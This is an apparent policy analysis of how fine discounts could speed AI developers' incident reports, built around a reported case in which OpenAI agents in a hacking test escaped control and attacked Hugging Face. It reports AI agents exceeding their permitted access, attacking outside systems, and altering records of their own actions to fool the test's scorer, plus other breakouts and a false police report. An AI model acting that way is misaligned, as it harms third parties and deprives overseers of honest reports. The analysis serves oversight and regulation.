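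Mission Local says the period under review ran from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini says it ran from 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warnings in May and the days when OpenAI discovered the incident, attributed it and decided to announce it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. He also said the company seemed to have carried on as usual despite the red flags.

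According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In OpenAI's own account, however, the company's alert on 19 July started the investigation. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face after finding some of its credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face's evidence helped to confirm the link.

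The disagreement affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for finding the incident, but hardly changes the length of the delay. In both versions, OpenAI learned of the intrusion about a week after it ended. It is also unclear whether anyone senior understood the warnings before 11 July, which matters more because a discount might have changed that person's decision.

### What disclosure brought OpenAI

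Thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records, asked it to stop the type of hacking test that led to the intrusion, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

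OpenAI's public statement helped them decide what to ask for. Three of their eleven requests for records quote it, and one of these repeats its admission that models had used exposed login details on other services. The Alabama Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) later in August. It defined the intrusion largely by what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, and it dated the versions it meant so later edits would not change the scope. It also demanded everything about when OpenAI became aware of the intrusion, which could settle some open questions about the delay.

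California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight.

According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. The state says its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

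Much of the detail in the lawsuit matches what the companies and their reviewers had already published. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) lists some of the lawsuit's figures: about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 that joined the attack, and roughly 17,600 hostile actions. The first two match the findings of METR and Redwood, which OpenAI had asked to review the incident and had given data. The third comes from Hugging Face. California also relies on OpenAI's published safety framework, alleging that the company failed to do the continuous monitoring the framework called for.

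OpenAI said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. It pointed to its technical report, the outside review, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also objected that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes this reply from CNBC.

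This case is not a simple argument for disclosing less, though another company's lawyers might read it as one. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face would probably have identified it anyway, and states would then have investigated a company that had hidden its role. OpenAI's openness mainly added the history of earlier warnings, which did not appear in Hugging Face's records. California now alleges that the company ignored or missed such warnings. The effect of disclosing them is still uncertain, because Reuters had reported some of them on 24 July, citing people familiar with OpenAI's tests, a month before the company published its report.

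The lawsuit also criticises OpenAI for what it withheld. OpenAI might have avoided that criticism by giving Bonta's office a full list of the 80 incidents, but the state could have used the list as evidence of further violations, and no law promised OpenAI any credit for supplying it.

The penalty is very hard to predict, so a percentage discount would be hard to value. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions, they would owe $88m. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any gains from the alleged misconduct, and a court order restricting its conduct could cost the company more than either sum.

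### Why California's incident law did not apply

SB 53, California's law on reporting AI incidents, played no part in OpenAI's announcement. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1bn. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

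METR and Redwood found that the agents had altered records of their own actions to fool the system that scored the test, so the law's category for deceptive models might have seemed to fit. However, KQED reports that the law's exclusion for tests covers the one OpenAI was running. That reading is open to argument, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, but a developer that wanted to keep quiet could easily have relied on the exclusion.

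Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53, so it could not have owed a penalty for reporting late, and a discount on that penalty would have had no effect. California had to sue under general laws on business practices and nuisance.

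### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led at least one competitor, Anthropic, to review its past hacking tests. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, after a badly configured test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic published this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

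Those nine days cover the search, the attribution and the decision to publish. As at OpenAI, the obstacle to earlier reporting was discovering the incidents. All three had already happened when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for them. A discount counted from discovery would have given Anthropic no reason to start that search.

Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company judged that its models had acted recklessly, discounting evidence that they were attacking real systems. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in any of the four cases.

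Meta and Google disclosed incidents after Anthropic did. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack Meta, like Anthropic, said one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. In September, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported on intrusions that Google had confirmed. The order of events suggests that the earlier disclosures encouraged the later ones, but the link is less certain than for Anthropic because journalists were by then also asking every large developer about such incidents.

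More cases became public during the autumn. On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several cases, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Developers that had disclosed their own incidents were sued alongside OpenAI, although some of the listed cases had become public through the press.

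Cartels show a similar pattern, where a raid on one prompts members of others to apply for leniency. Once one developer has admitted that its model broke into another company, other developers have more reason to expect questions about their own tests. They may also expect less damage from coming forward, because customers can see that the problem is widespread.

In the reporting model, both changes reduce the discount needed. In the first section's example, a developer with £20m of outside losses and a 20% chance of detection needed a discount of 230%. If a competitor's disclosure raised the chance of detection to 40% and reduced the outside losses to £5m, a 70% discount would be enough. Real developers came forward without any discount, so some of them must have thought silence was even riskier than in this example, or had other reasons to be open.

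Nobody knows how many developers had similar incidents and did not disclose them. In late July, KQED reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had not disclosed any, and warned that this did not mean none had happened. Within about two months, two of those companies had confirmed incidents of their own.

The effect on competitors is a stronger argument for early reports than the day OpenAI might have saved in July. If OpenAI had reported the takeover on 5 July and a regulator had passed the warning to Anthropic that day, Anthropic would have published its three incidents by 14 July instead of 30 July, assuming it responded as quickly as it later did. But a warning about a near miss inside OpenAI's network would have been less alarming than news of a real break-in, so Anthropic might not have searched as hard.

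## What differs when the reporter is a firm

A guilty defendant usually knows what they did before the police arrive, but a company may not know about its own incident. Anthropic, for example, learned that its models had broken into three organisations only by going back through old tests. Before a company can report an incident, someone has to notice it, the news has to reach a person with the authority to report it, and that person has to decide whether to do so. A discount on the fine that shrinks as the company waits mostly affects that decision, which may be a small part of the delay.

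### What a company knows

If a discount starts shrinking on the day a firm discovers an incident, the law has to define whose discovery counts as the firm's. In criminal cases, English courts traditionally looked for a company's "directing mind and will", someone so senior that the courts treated that person's state of mind as the company's. In 1971 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the manager of a Tesco branch was not senior enough. The on-call staff at OpenAI who traced an alert to misbehaving agents on 27 June would probably not have been senior enough either.

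Parliament has since widened it, first for economic crimes in 2023 and then for every offence. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, a company can also be guilty of an offence committed by a senior manager. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a senior manager is anyone with real influence over decisions, whatever their job title, and that good compliance procedures are no defence. The head of a testing team might now count as a senior manager, though an engineer on the night shift still would not.

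In 1987 a US federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, and the appeals court approved that instruction.

EU data-protection authorities can fine a company even if its senior managers did not know about the violation. In a 2023 case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority can do so without identifying the person responsible, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently.

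These rules are for deciding guilt, but a reporting scheme could use any of them to start its clock. Suppose one engineer sees odd traffic on Monday, a colleague knows that the model should have been offline, and they compare notes on Thursday. Executives read about it the following Tuesday. Pooling what employees know would start the clock on Monday, and a senior-manager test might not start it until eight days later. Under the EPA's test for pollution, the clock starts when any one employee has good reason to suspect a violation, which here would probably be Thursday. That test seems the best of the three because it gives executives a reason to have warnings passed on quickly, without penalising the company for the days before anyone had connected the two facts.

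### A reason not to look

Whichever test applies, a developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents. In one example, the base penalty is £10m, outside losses are £5m, the concealment penalty is £5m and the chance of outside detection is 40%. With a 70% discount, a developer that knows about an incident expects to lose £8m whether it reports or keeps quiet. A developer that never looked would not face the concealment penalty, so it expects to lose only £6m. Even if monitoring were free, the discount would have to reach 90% before finding and reporting the incident cost no more than never finding it.

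Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, described a similar problem in 1994. If a company is liable for every crime its employees commit at work, better monitoring mainly uncovers more crimes for which it will be penalised. Arlen says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* that such strict liability will not induce firms to report themselves. American sentencing guidelines try to correct this. Arlen and Kahan explain in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* that a firm faces a higher penalty if it had no effective compliance programme, failed to report a crime it had detected, or did not co-operate.

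AI developers do miss things. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training or test runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents. But Hugging Face was the victim and had every reason to look, and its first automated scan found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that it later recovered by another method. So the gaps are not good evidence that developers are avoiding bad news. Monitoring is difficult and expensive. Developers also have their own reasons to monitor, since an escaped model may do more damage the longer it runs.

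A regulator could add a penalty for inadequate monitoring. If that penalty were £5m, a developer that had not looked for incidents would also expect to lose £8m, and the discount needed would fall back to 70%. The regulator could also give more credit for incidents that a firm finds through its own checks, as the EPA does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour of this kind, with reduced penalties or immunity for developers that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The safe harbour would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases.

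### Who gains from a report

A discount for early disclosure goes to the company, so it may do very little for the person who decides whether to report, whereas a defendant who pleads guilty early personally serves the shorter sentence.

Suppose the head of testing owns 0.1% of the developer's shares and would lose a £200,000 bonus if the escape became public. Halving a £10m penalty would save the company £5m, and the head of testing's share of that would be £5,000. Even waiving the whole penalty would raise that share to only £10,000.

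Other people at the company have their own reasons to speak up or wait. The engineers who found the fault may want to warn the victim, while those who built the test environment may fear blame. Existing investors may want a funding round to close before the news gets out, but new investors would want to hear it before they commit money. Lawyers may worry about what a written investigation would reveal in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes evidence from cyber insurance that fear of liability leads companies to suppress forensic findings that could have helped others prevent attacks.

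Chief executives usually own more shares than a head of testing, so they would lose more if a fine lowered the share price, but investors may not care much about the fine either. Coffee (2022) argues that American corporate fines, even record ones, seldom affect share prices, and that companies rarely report themselves despite the legal incentives. If a £10m fine would not move the share price, neither would a £5m discount.

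Leniency towards the company may even protect the executives responsible. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* presents a model in which the deterrence of senior executives first falls and then rises as the company's sanctions become more lenient. This is probably because a modest discount reduces the executives' losses on their shares but is too small to make the company report them, whereas a large one may prompt a report that exposes them to punishment. The model concerns deliberate crime, so it applies less well to an accidental escape.

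Personal liability can make executives more or less willing to report an incident, depending on what they are liable for. If they are liable for the incident itself, reporting it exposes them, which gives them another reason to keep quiet. If they are liable only for hiding it, a prompt report protects them. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of concealing a data breach from federal regulators. He received three years' probation, while Uber avoided prosecution by co-operating.

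NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires countries to make it possible to hold a company's management liable when the company breaches its security duties. But in the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, that liability applies to the article on security measures, not the separate article on reporting incidents.

Changing executives' pay may not be enough. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, thinks civil liability and private pay arrangements both have limited effects on managers' behaviour, which is one reason people turn to criminal law. But threatening individuals can delay reports, because an engineer who expects to become the scapegoat will be slow to raise the alarm. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, describes how companies and their employees shift the risk of liability onto one another, and how prosecutors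 may pursue subordinates while sparing a large company the criminal charge. A scheme would therefore need to protect employees who promptly pass on a warning.

Rewards for whistleblowers change how much the engineer stands to gain from reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1m. At 20%, an engineer who exposed the £10m case would receive £2m. The head of testing would then have to consider that anyone on the team could claim the reward. But engineers might go straight to the regulator when telling their manager would have stopped the model sooner. The commission addresses this by letting employees report internally first. If they contact the commission within 120 days, it treats them as having reported on the date they told their employer.

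### Money and repeated dealings

Most people fear prison enough to accept a smaller discount rather than gamble on a trial. A large company is more likely to be risk-neutral, so it needs a discount at least as large as the model's minimum.

A small developer may be harder still to persuade, because it cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are worth £8m and the chance of detection is 40%, the expected cost of silence is at most £3.2m. Reporting would cost it £5m in outside losses even if the regulator waived the whole penalty. Raising the penalty for concealment would make no difference, since the company could not pay it.

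However, a developer will deal with its regulator again. It may need approval for its next model or want officials to accept its account of the next incident. If being caught in a cover-up would cost it £10m in lost trust, that loss acts like an addition to the penalty for concealment. At a 40% chance of detection, it would reduce the discount needed by 40 percentage points. Repeated dealings can therefore replace much of the discount, provided the regulator keeps track of who reported promptly and does not become too friendly with the companies it supervises.

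Because the stakes are lower, the regulator could also offer a larger discount, such as 70% or 80%, without worrying that innocent people would go to prison. It would still have to keep the discounted penalty high enough to discourage carelessness.

### Penalties the regulator cannot waive

In an ordinary English case, one court decides the defendant's sentence, and the plea discount applies to all of it. An AI developer may have to answer to several regulators, the firm whose records its model copied, that firm's customers and authorities abroad. For example, another regulator's promise would not have prevented California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

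Suppose five authorities could each fine the developer £10m for the same incident. If only one of them offers a 50% discount, the developer saves £5m out of £50m, or 10%. The other four fines count as outside losses. With a 40% chance of detection, a £5m concealment penalty and no lawsuits, that authority would need to offer a 280% discount to make reporting worthwhile. If all five agreed on the same discount, 56% would be enough.

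Agreement among authorities is difficult even within one country. Germany's new law on supervising AI systems, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Federal Network Agency the main authority but assigns supervision of many financial systems to the financial regulator, and of others to the states or to product-safety authorities. The data-protection authorities have their own powers if a model copies personal records.

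German data protection has the same problem. A bill from the upper house of parliament, *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2026), would make one authority's assessment of a data-processing system binding on the others, as long as the system was essentially unchanged. The federal government welcomed the aim but objected to parts of the bill, mainly because the constitution restricts joint administration by the federal government and the states.

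NIS2 offers a narrower solution. If a data-protection authority has fined a company, the cybersecurity authority cannot fine it again for the same conduct. A similar rule could prevent multiple AI penalties for the same conduct within the EU, but it would not bind California.

Limiting private claims against firms that report would take legislation, such as the EU's limits on damages for cartel members that receive immunity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that clearer liability rules could help companies share what they find, but warns against blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. Of the differences between a defendant and a firm, losses beyond the penalty probably weaken the discount most, though they affect whether a firm reports far more than when it reports.

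### The right to stay silent

A defendant can refuse to help the prosecution, so a court has to offer something in return for a guilty plea. Companies have much weaker rights to silence, and the law can simply order them to report:

| | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| England | Can claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but a statute can override it | Have the same privilege, with further limits on using compelled answers at trial |
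| Germany | Have no constitutional privilege, though some statutes give protection | Have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves |
| EU law | Must supply facts and documents, but need not admit a breach | Can stay silent if an answer could lead to a punitive fine or criminal liability |
| United States | Have no privilege under the Fifth Amendment | Can refuse to testify against themselves, but must hand over company records they hold |

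In England, the House of Lords ruled in 2000 that a waste company had to answer a council's questions even though its answers might help to convict it. The trial judge could decide later whether to exclude those answers from evidence. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1997 that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, because the privilege rests on human dignity. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that the president of two companies had to produce their records even if these incriminated him, although prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had produced them.

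The EU rule comes from *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case. Under it, a regulator could require a developer to say what a model had copied, but not to admit that it had broken the law. A discount for early reports should likewise depend only on disclosing the facts, unlike the larger discount that HDI Global missed at the PRA.

Companies have weaker rights than individuals, so a regulator can combine the discount with a duty to report and penalise silence, which makes a timing rule easier to enforce. But at a small developer, the founder who signs the report may also be the one a prosecutor would charge, and would then have good reason to delay unless the law limits how the authorities can use the report.

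### Limits on using a report as evidence

German law has a strong limit of this kind. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell the authorities about most breaches of personal data. Section 43(4) of the Federal Data Protection Act, in BlnBDI's *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (2025), lets the authorities use that report in proceedings to fine the company only if the company consents. Section 42(4) sets the same rule for criminal proceedings. Both sections also protect close relatives of the person who reported. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change these sections, and the upper house's bill would not change them either.

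The protection can be worth as much as a large discount. If the authority could fine the developer only when it would have found the evidence anyway, a developer with a 40% chance of detection would expect to pay £4m of a £10m penalty after reporting, which is equivalent to a 60% discount. At a 20% chance, it is equivalent to an 80% discount. The limit therefore offers most to the firms with the best-hidden incidents, and the regulator does not need to know which firms those are.

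The protection is worth less in practice, because officials can use a report to decide where to look, and the two sections do not expressly rule out the evidence they find that way. The sections also do not stop victims from using the report in a civil claim. Their wording does not distinguish a report made on the first day from one made on the thirtieth. An AI law could do so by protecting only reports that arrive before a deadline.

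NIS2, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing, gives companies that report weaker protection. Under the directive, merely notifying the authorities of an incident must not increase a company's liability (European Union, 2022). This rule stops a country from penalising the act of reporting, but not from using the facts in the report to prove that security was poor. Countries also cannot impose extra obligations on a company because it reported voluntarily, though the directive makes an exception for investigating and prosecuting crimes.

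NIS2 remains in force. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025, which Osborne Clarke (2025) marked on the text, but the consolidated version listed as current in June 2026 still dated from December 2022 (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022).

### Trivial, premature and late reports

The nearest equivalent of a false guilty plea is a report of an incident that was not serious or did not happen. One such report does little harm, but hundreds could make a report of a serious incident easy to miss.

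A discount encourages developers to report events that probably aren't serious. Suppose an odd entry in a log has a 1% chance of turning out to be a serious incident with a £10m penalty. An immediate report that secures a 50% discount is then worth £50,000 to the developer on average. If reporting costs less than that, the developer will report every such entry it finds.

The GDPR suggests that a short deadline can lead firms to contact a regulator about incidents they don't need to report. Since May 2018, companies have had to report a personal-data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. In a speech that September, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *CBI Cyber Security*, James Dipple-Johnstone of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, said that the ICO's reporting line was receiving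 about 500 calls a week. About a third of the callers decided, after talking to an official, that they didn't need to report their breach. According to Pinsent Masons, Dipple-Johnstone thought that some organisations reported to be transparent or to manage their perceived risk, while others believed they had to report everything.

Those figures come from the first months of a new law, when companies were still learning the threshold for reporting. They also show that a phone call was enough to filter out roughly 170 unnecessary reports a week. An AI regulator would hear from far fewer companies but might need much longer to understand each incident.

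Companies over-reported breaches, but many of their reports were still late. Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported “late” to ICO* (2020) found that 7,340 of the 21,705 breaches reported since May 2018, or 34%, had missed the 72-hour limit. Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported “late” to ICO* (2022) found little improvement. Some companies may have had good reasons, but the figures do not include them. Under the GDPR, authorities setting a fine must already consider whether the company reported its own breach, but the law sets no percentage or schedule for a discount. A deadline with a vague promise of credit therefore leaves many reports late. Whether a published discount that shrinks over time would do better has not been tested under the GDPR.

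A regulator can reduce the flood of reports by letting developers make a short first report and withdraw it without penalty if the incident proves harmless. It can also separate urgent reports from the rest. NIS2 allows authorities to deal with compulsory reports before voluntary ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests compulsory reporting where information is most critical and incentives for voluntary reports elsewhere. Under that arrangement, the regulator would deal with a report that a model had copied customer records before a report that a model had tried and failed to enter a restricted system.

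## A trial scheme for AI developers, worked with numbers

The scheme in this table is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. Its discount falls in steps, as the English plea discount does, and the scheme also uses the EPA's test for discovery and the staged reports in the European Code of Practice.

| Part of the scheme | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start of the clock | When any employee or contractor has good reason to believe that a serious incident has or may have happened |
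| Discount on the base penalty | 50% within 24 hours, one third within 72 hours, 10% within 15 days, then nothing |
| First notice | A short form stating what the developer knows and what it does not |
| Full report | Within 60 days of the first notice, with updates every four weeks |
| Cut-off | Outside detection |
| Near misses | No penalty if the developer reports in good faith within 72 hours |
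| Exclusions | Deliberate breaches, recent repeats, withheld facts, and failure to contain the model or warn the victim |

### Reasons for the rules

The clock starts when a person sees a warning, because a discount cannot influence anyone before then. Under the EPA's test, an engineer who reads a clear log starts the clock even if they decide to ignore it.

The main alternative is to start the discount period when a competent developer should have discovered the incident. That would penalise poor monitoring, but it would also discourage some reports. A developer that found an old intrusion by reviewing its past tests, as Anthropic did, might learn that its discount had expired months earlier. It is better to penalise poor monitoring separately.

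A customer's complaint or a worried message from a colleague should be able to start the clock, because an automatic alert alone would be too narrow a test. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The largest discount goes to reports within 24 hours because victims can still change stolen passwords then, before anyone uses them. The 72-hour and 15-day steps match deadlines that developers may already face. A single deadline would be simpler, but it would give nothing to a developer that narrowly missed it. When the EPA's limit was ten days, 53 of its first 274 disclosures came late, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, and about half of the late ones met every other condition.

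The first notice should require less information than the initial report under the European Code. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can record that it does not yet know something. A notice due within a day should need only the model, the systems it reached, any known victims, whether the model is still running, and when staff first saw a warning. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's template does not define an incident's "end date", which could mean the day the harm stopped or the day the developer fixed the fault. The form should define each date and let the developer mark it as known, estimated or unknown.

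Sixty days should be long enough for a full report in most cases. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The Code's 60 days instead start when the company has resolved the incident, which suits a long investigation but lets the company influence its own deadline.

The discount ends once someone outside the developer detects the incident, because a later report gives the regulator less information. Offering a smaller discount for reports after detection lowers the expected penalty for staying silent, as it does with corporate settlements. If the chance of detection is 50%, a 10% discount after detection adds five percentage points to the discount the regulator must offer beforehand.

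Copying the EPA's exclusion for serious harm would leave out the incidents regulators most need to hear about, so this scheme excludes deliberate breaches instead. It keeps the EPA's rule on repeat violations, which denies the discount for a closely related violation at the same site within three years.

Near misses get a full waiver because they are easy to hide. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits for AI companies that disclose them. The waiver still needs a deadline because a near miss can escalate quickly. Only six days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, the agents entered Hugging Face.

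### Credit for a report the law already requires

Developers often have a legal duty to report, and regulators are reluctant to reward companies for obeying the law. Self-reporting is a factor in GDPR fines, but the guidelines of the EDPB, the board of Europe's data-protection authorities, treat a legally required notification as neutral. Reporting may lower a fine only if the company does it on its own initiative, before the authority knows about the infringement. The Information Commissioner's *Data Protection Fining Guidance*, which applies in the UK, gives no credit for compulsory notifications "even if made promptly".

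American prosecutors follow a similar rule. Under the policy, a company's disclosure does not count as voluntary if the company already had to make it to the Department of Justice, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy with Broader Reach* (2026). Telling only a regulator generally does not qualify either, according to the National Law Review. A developer that reported an incident to California's emergency office but not to the Department of Justice would therefore probably miss the main benefit of the federal policy.

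These rules make sense where a discount would simply pay companies for meeting a deadline they were going to meet anyway. But a law that allows 15 days does not require a report on the first. A regulator could reward the extra speed, give the same credit to every report that arrives on time, or add a penalty for lateness. For a developer with a base penalty of $300m and a 15-day legal limit, and ignoring the risk of outside detection, the three rules compare as follows:

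| Rule | Cost of waiting past 24 hours | Cost of missing the legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Larger discount for beating the deadline (the sample scale) | $50m | $30m |
| Flat 30% off the penalty for the underlying breach | Nothing | $90m |
| Extra $10m for each day late | Nothing | $10m a day |

Only the sample scale gives the developer a reason to report on the first day. The flat discount is easier to administer, but it mostly rewards compliance. A lateness penalty keeps the full penalty for the underlying breach, so it does not weaken deterrence, but it has no effect before the deadline. If the lateness penalty grows without limit, it also discourages developers that are already very late from reporting.

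The best combination is probably a discount on the penalty for the underlying breach if the developer reports before the deadline, and a fixed extra penalty if it knowingly stays silent after the deadline.

The discounts in the sample scale would also have to end at the legal deadline. The FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour deadline, so a 10% discount on the fifteenth day would reward a report that was 12 days late. The European Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the 10% step would have to end on the fifth day for those incidents.

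Data-protection authorities reward companies for limiting the damage. In one of the EDPB's invented examples, a car-rental company helps customers replace stolen identity documents and pays their fees, and the authority lowers its fine from €260,000 to €225,000. The sample scheme likewise makes the discount conditional on containing the model and warning the victim, because these steps help the public in ways that notification alone does not.

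But the EDPB also says that authorities cannot set reductions in advance through tables or percentages, which would rule out a published scale for data-protection fines. The AI Act has no such ban, but neither its *Article 101* nor the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides a discount for reporting or settling. The European Commission would have to announce one itself.

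### The discount needed under two penalties

Suppose a developer expects an incident to cost it L = $100m in lawsuits and lost customers, and faces no extra penalty for concealment. If the chance of detection is p and the base penalty is F, reporting is worthwhile only if the discount is at least (1 − p)(1 + L/F).

California's maximum penalty is $1m per violation, as Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* notes. At a 90% chance of detection, the discount would have to be

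(1 − 0.9) × (1 + 100/1) = 0.1 × 101 = 10.1, or 1,010%.

Staying silent would cost the developer $90.9m on average. Reporting would cost $100m even if California waived its whole penalty, so the state would have to pay the developer $9.1m to make reporting worthwhile.

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $50bn is 3% of that, or $1.5bn. At a 90% chance of detection, the necessary discount is

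(1 − 0.9) × (1 + 100/1,500) = 0.1 × 1.067 = 0.107, or about 11%.

At a 50% chance, it is

(1 − 0.5) × (1 + 100/1,500) = 0.5 × 1.067 = 0.533, or about 53%.

The top step of the sample scale is therefore large enough in the first European case and slightly too small in the second.

The European figures are optimistic because they assume the maximum fine. The Commission has not published a scale of its own, but the EDPB's guidelines give an idea of what one might look like. For a moderately serious infringement, they start at 10% to 20% of the legal maximum. Applied to $1.5bn, that would be $150m to $300m, and the discount needed would rise:

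| Expected fine | 90% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| $1m (California's maximum) | 1,010% | 5,050% |
| $150m | 17% | 83% |
| $300m | 13% | 67% |
| $1.5bn (EU maximum) | 11% | 53% |

The Commission can fine a company only within five years of the conduct ending, although any step in an investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. If the chance of detection over those five years is 50%, the chance in any one year is only about 13%. A developer with a well-hidden incident might think even that estimate is too high.

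With a base penalty of $1.5bn, a concealment penalty of $300m lowers the discount needed at a 50% chance of detection from 53% to 43%, a fall of ten percentage points (0.5 × 300/1,500). At a 90% chance, the discount needed falls by 18 points, enough that the developer would report without one.

In California, nearly all the incentive to disclose would have to come from the concealment penalty. At a 90% chance of detection and with no discount, that penalty would have to be at least $11.2m. A 50% discount on the $1m base penalty would reduce this only to $10.7m. At a 50% chance of detection, the concealment penalty would have to be about $100m with or without the discount.

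The European ceiling creates a different problem if it covers the incident and the concealment together. Suppose the Commission fined the developer $1bn for the incident and reserved the remaining $500m for concealment. The discount needed at a 50% chance of detection would fall from 53% to 30%, but a developer that reported would pay $700m in either case. Reserving part of the maximum is then another way of giving a discount. A concealment penalty adds pressure to report only if it raises the most a silent developer could have to pay.

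### Three incidents on the scale

For a moderately serious incident, a $300m fine is more plausible than the maximum, and leaves room for a $300m concealment penalty. If outside losses are still $100m, the scale works out as follows:

| First notice | Fine | Fine plus outside losses | Chance of detection above which reporting is cheaper | The same, with the concealment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
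| Within 24 hours | $150m | $250m | 63% | 36% |
| Within 72 hours | $200m | $300m | 75% | 43% |
| Within 15 days | $270m | $370m | 93% | 53% |
| Later | $300m | $400m | 100% | 57% |

Suppose an engineer sees at 9am on Monday that a model has copied another firm's records. If the developer sends its first notice by 9am on Tuesday, it pays $150m. If it waits two weeks to close a funding round, it pays $270m, so waiting would make financial sense only if it added more than $120m to the round.

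But a discount that shrinks over time can also discourage a developer that hesitates from reporting at all. If there is no concealment penalty and the developer puts the chance of detection at 70%, reporting on Monday costs less than staying silent. By Wednesday it costs more, and the developer has a reason never to report. With the concealment penalty, reporting costs less than silence even after the discount has gone. A regulator that adopted the scale without the concealment penalty might therefore get some reports sooner but never receive others.

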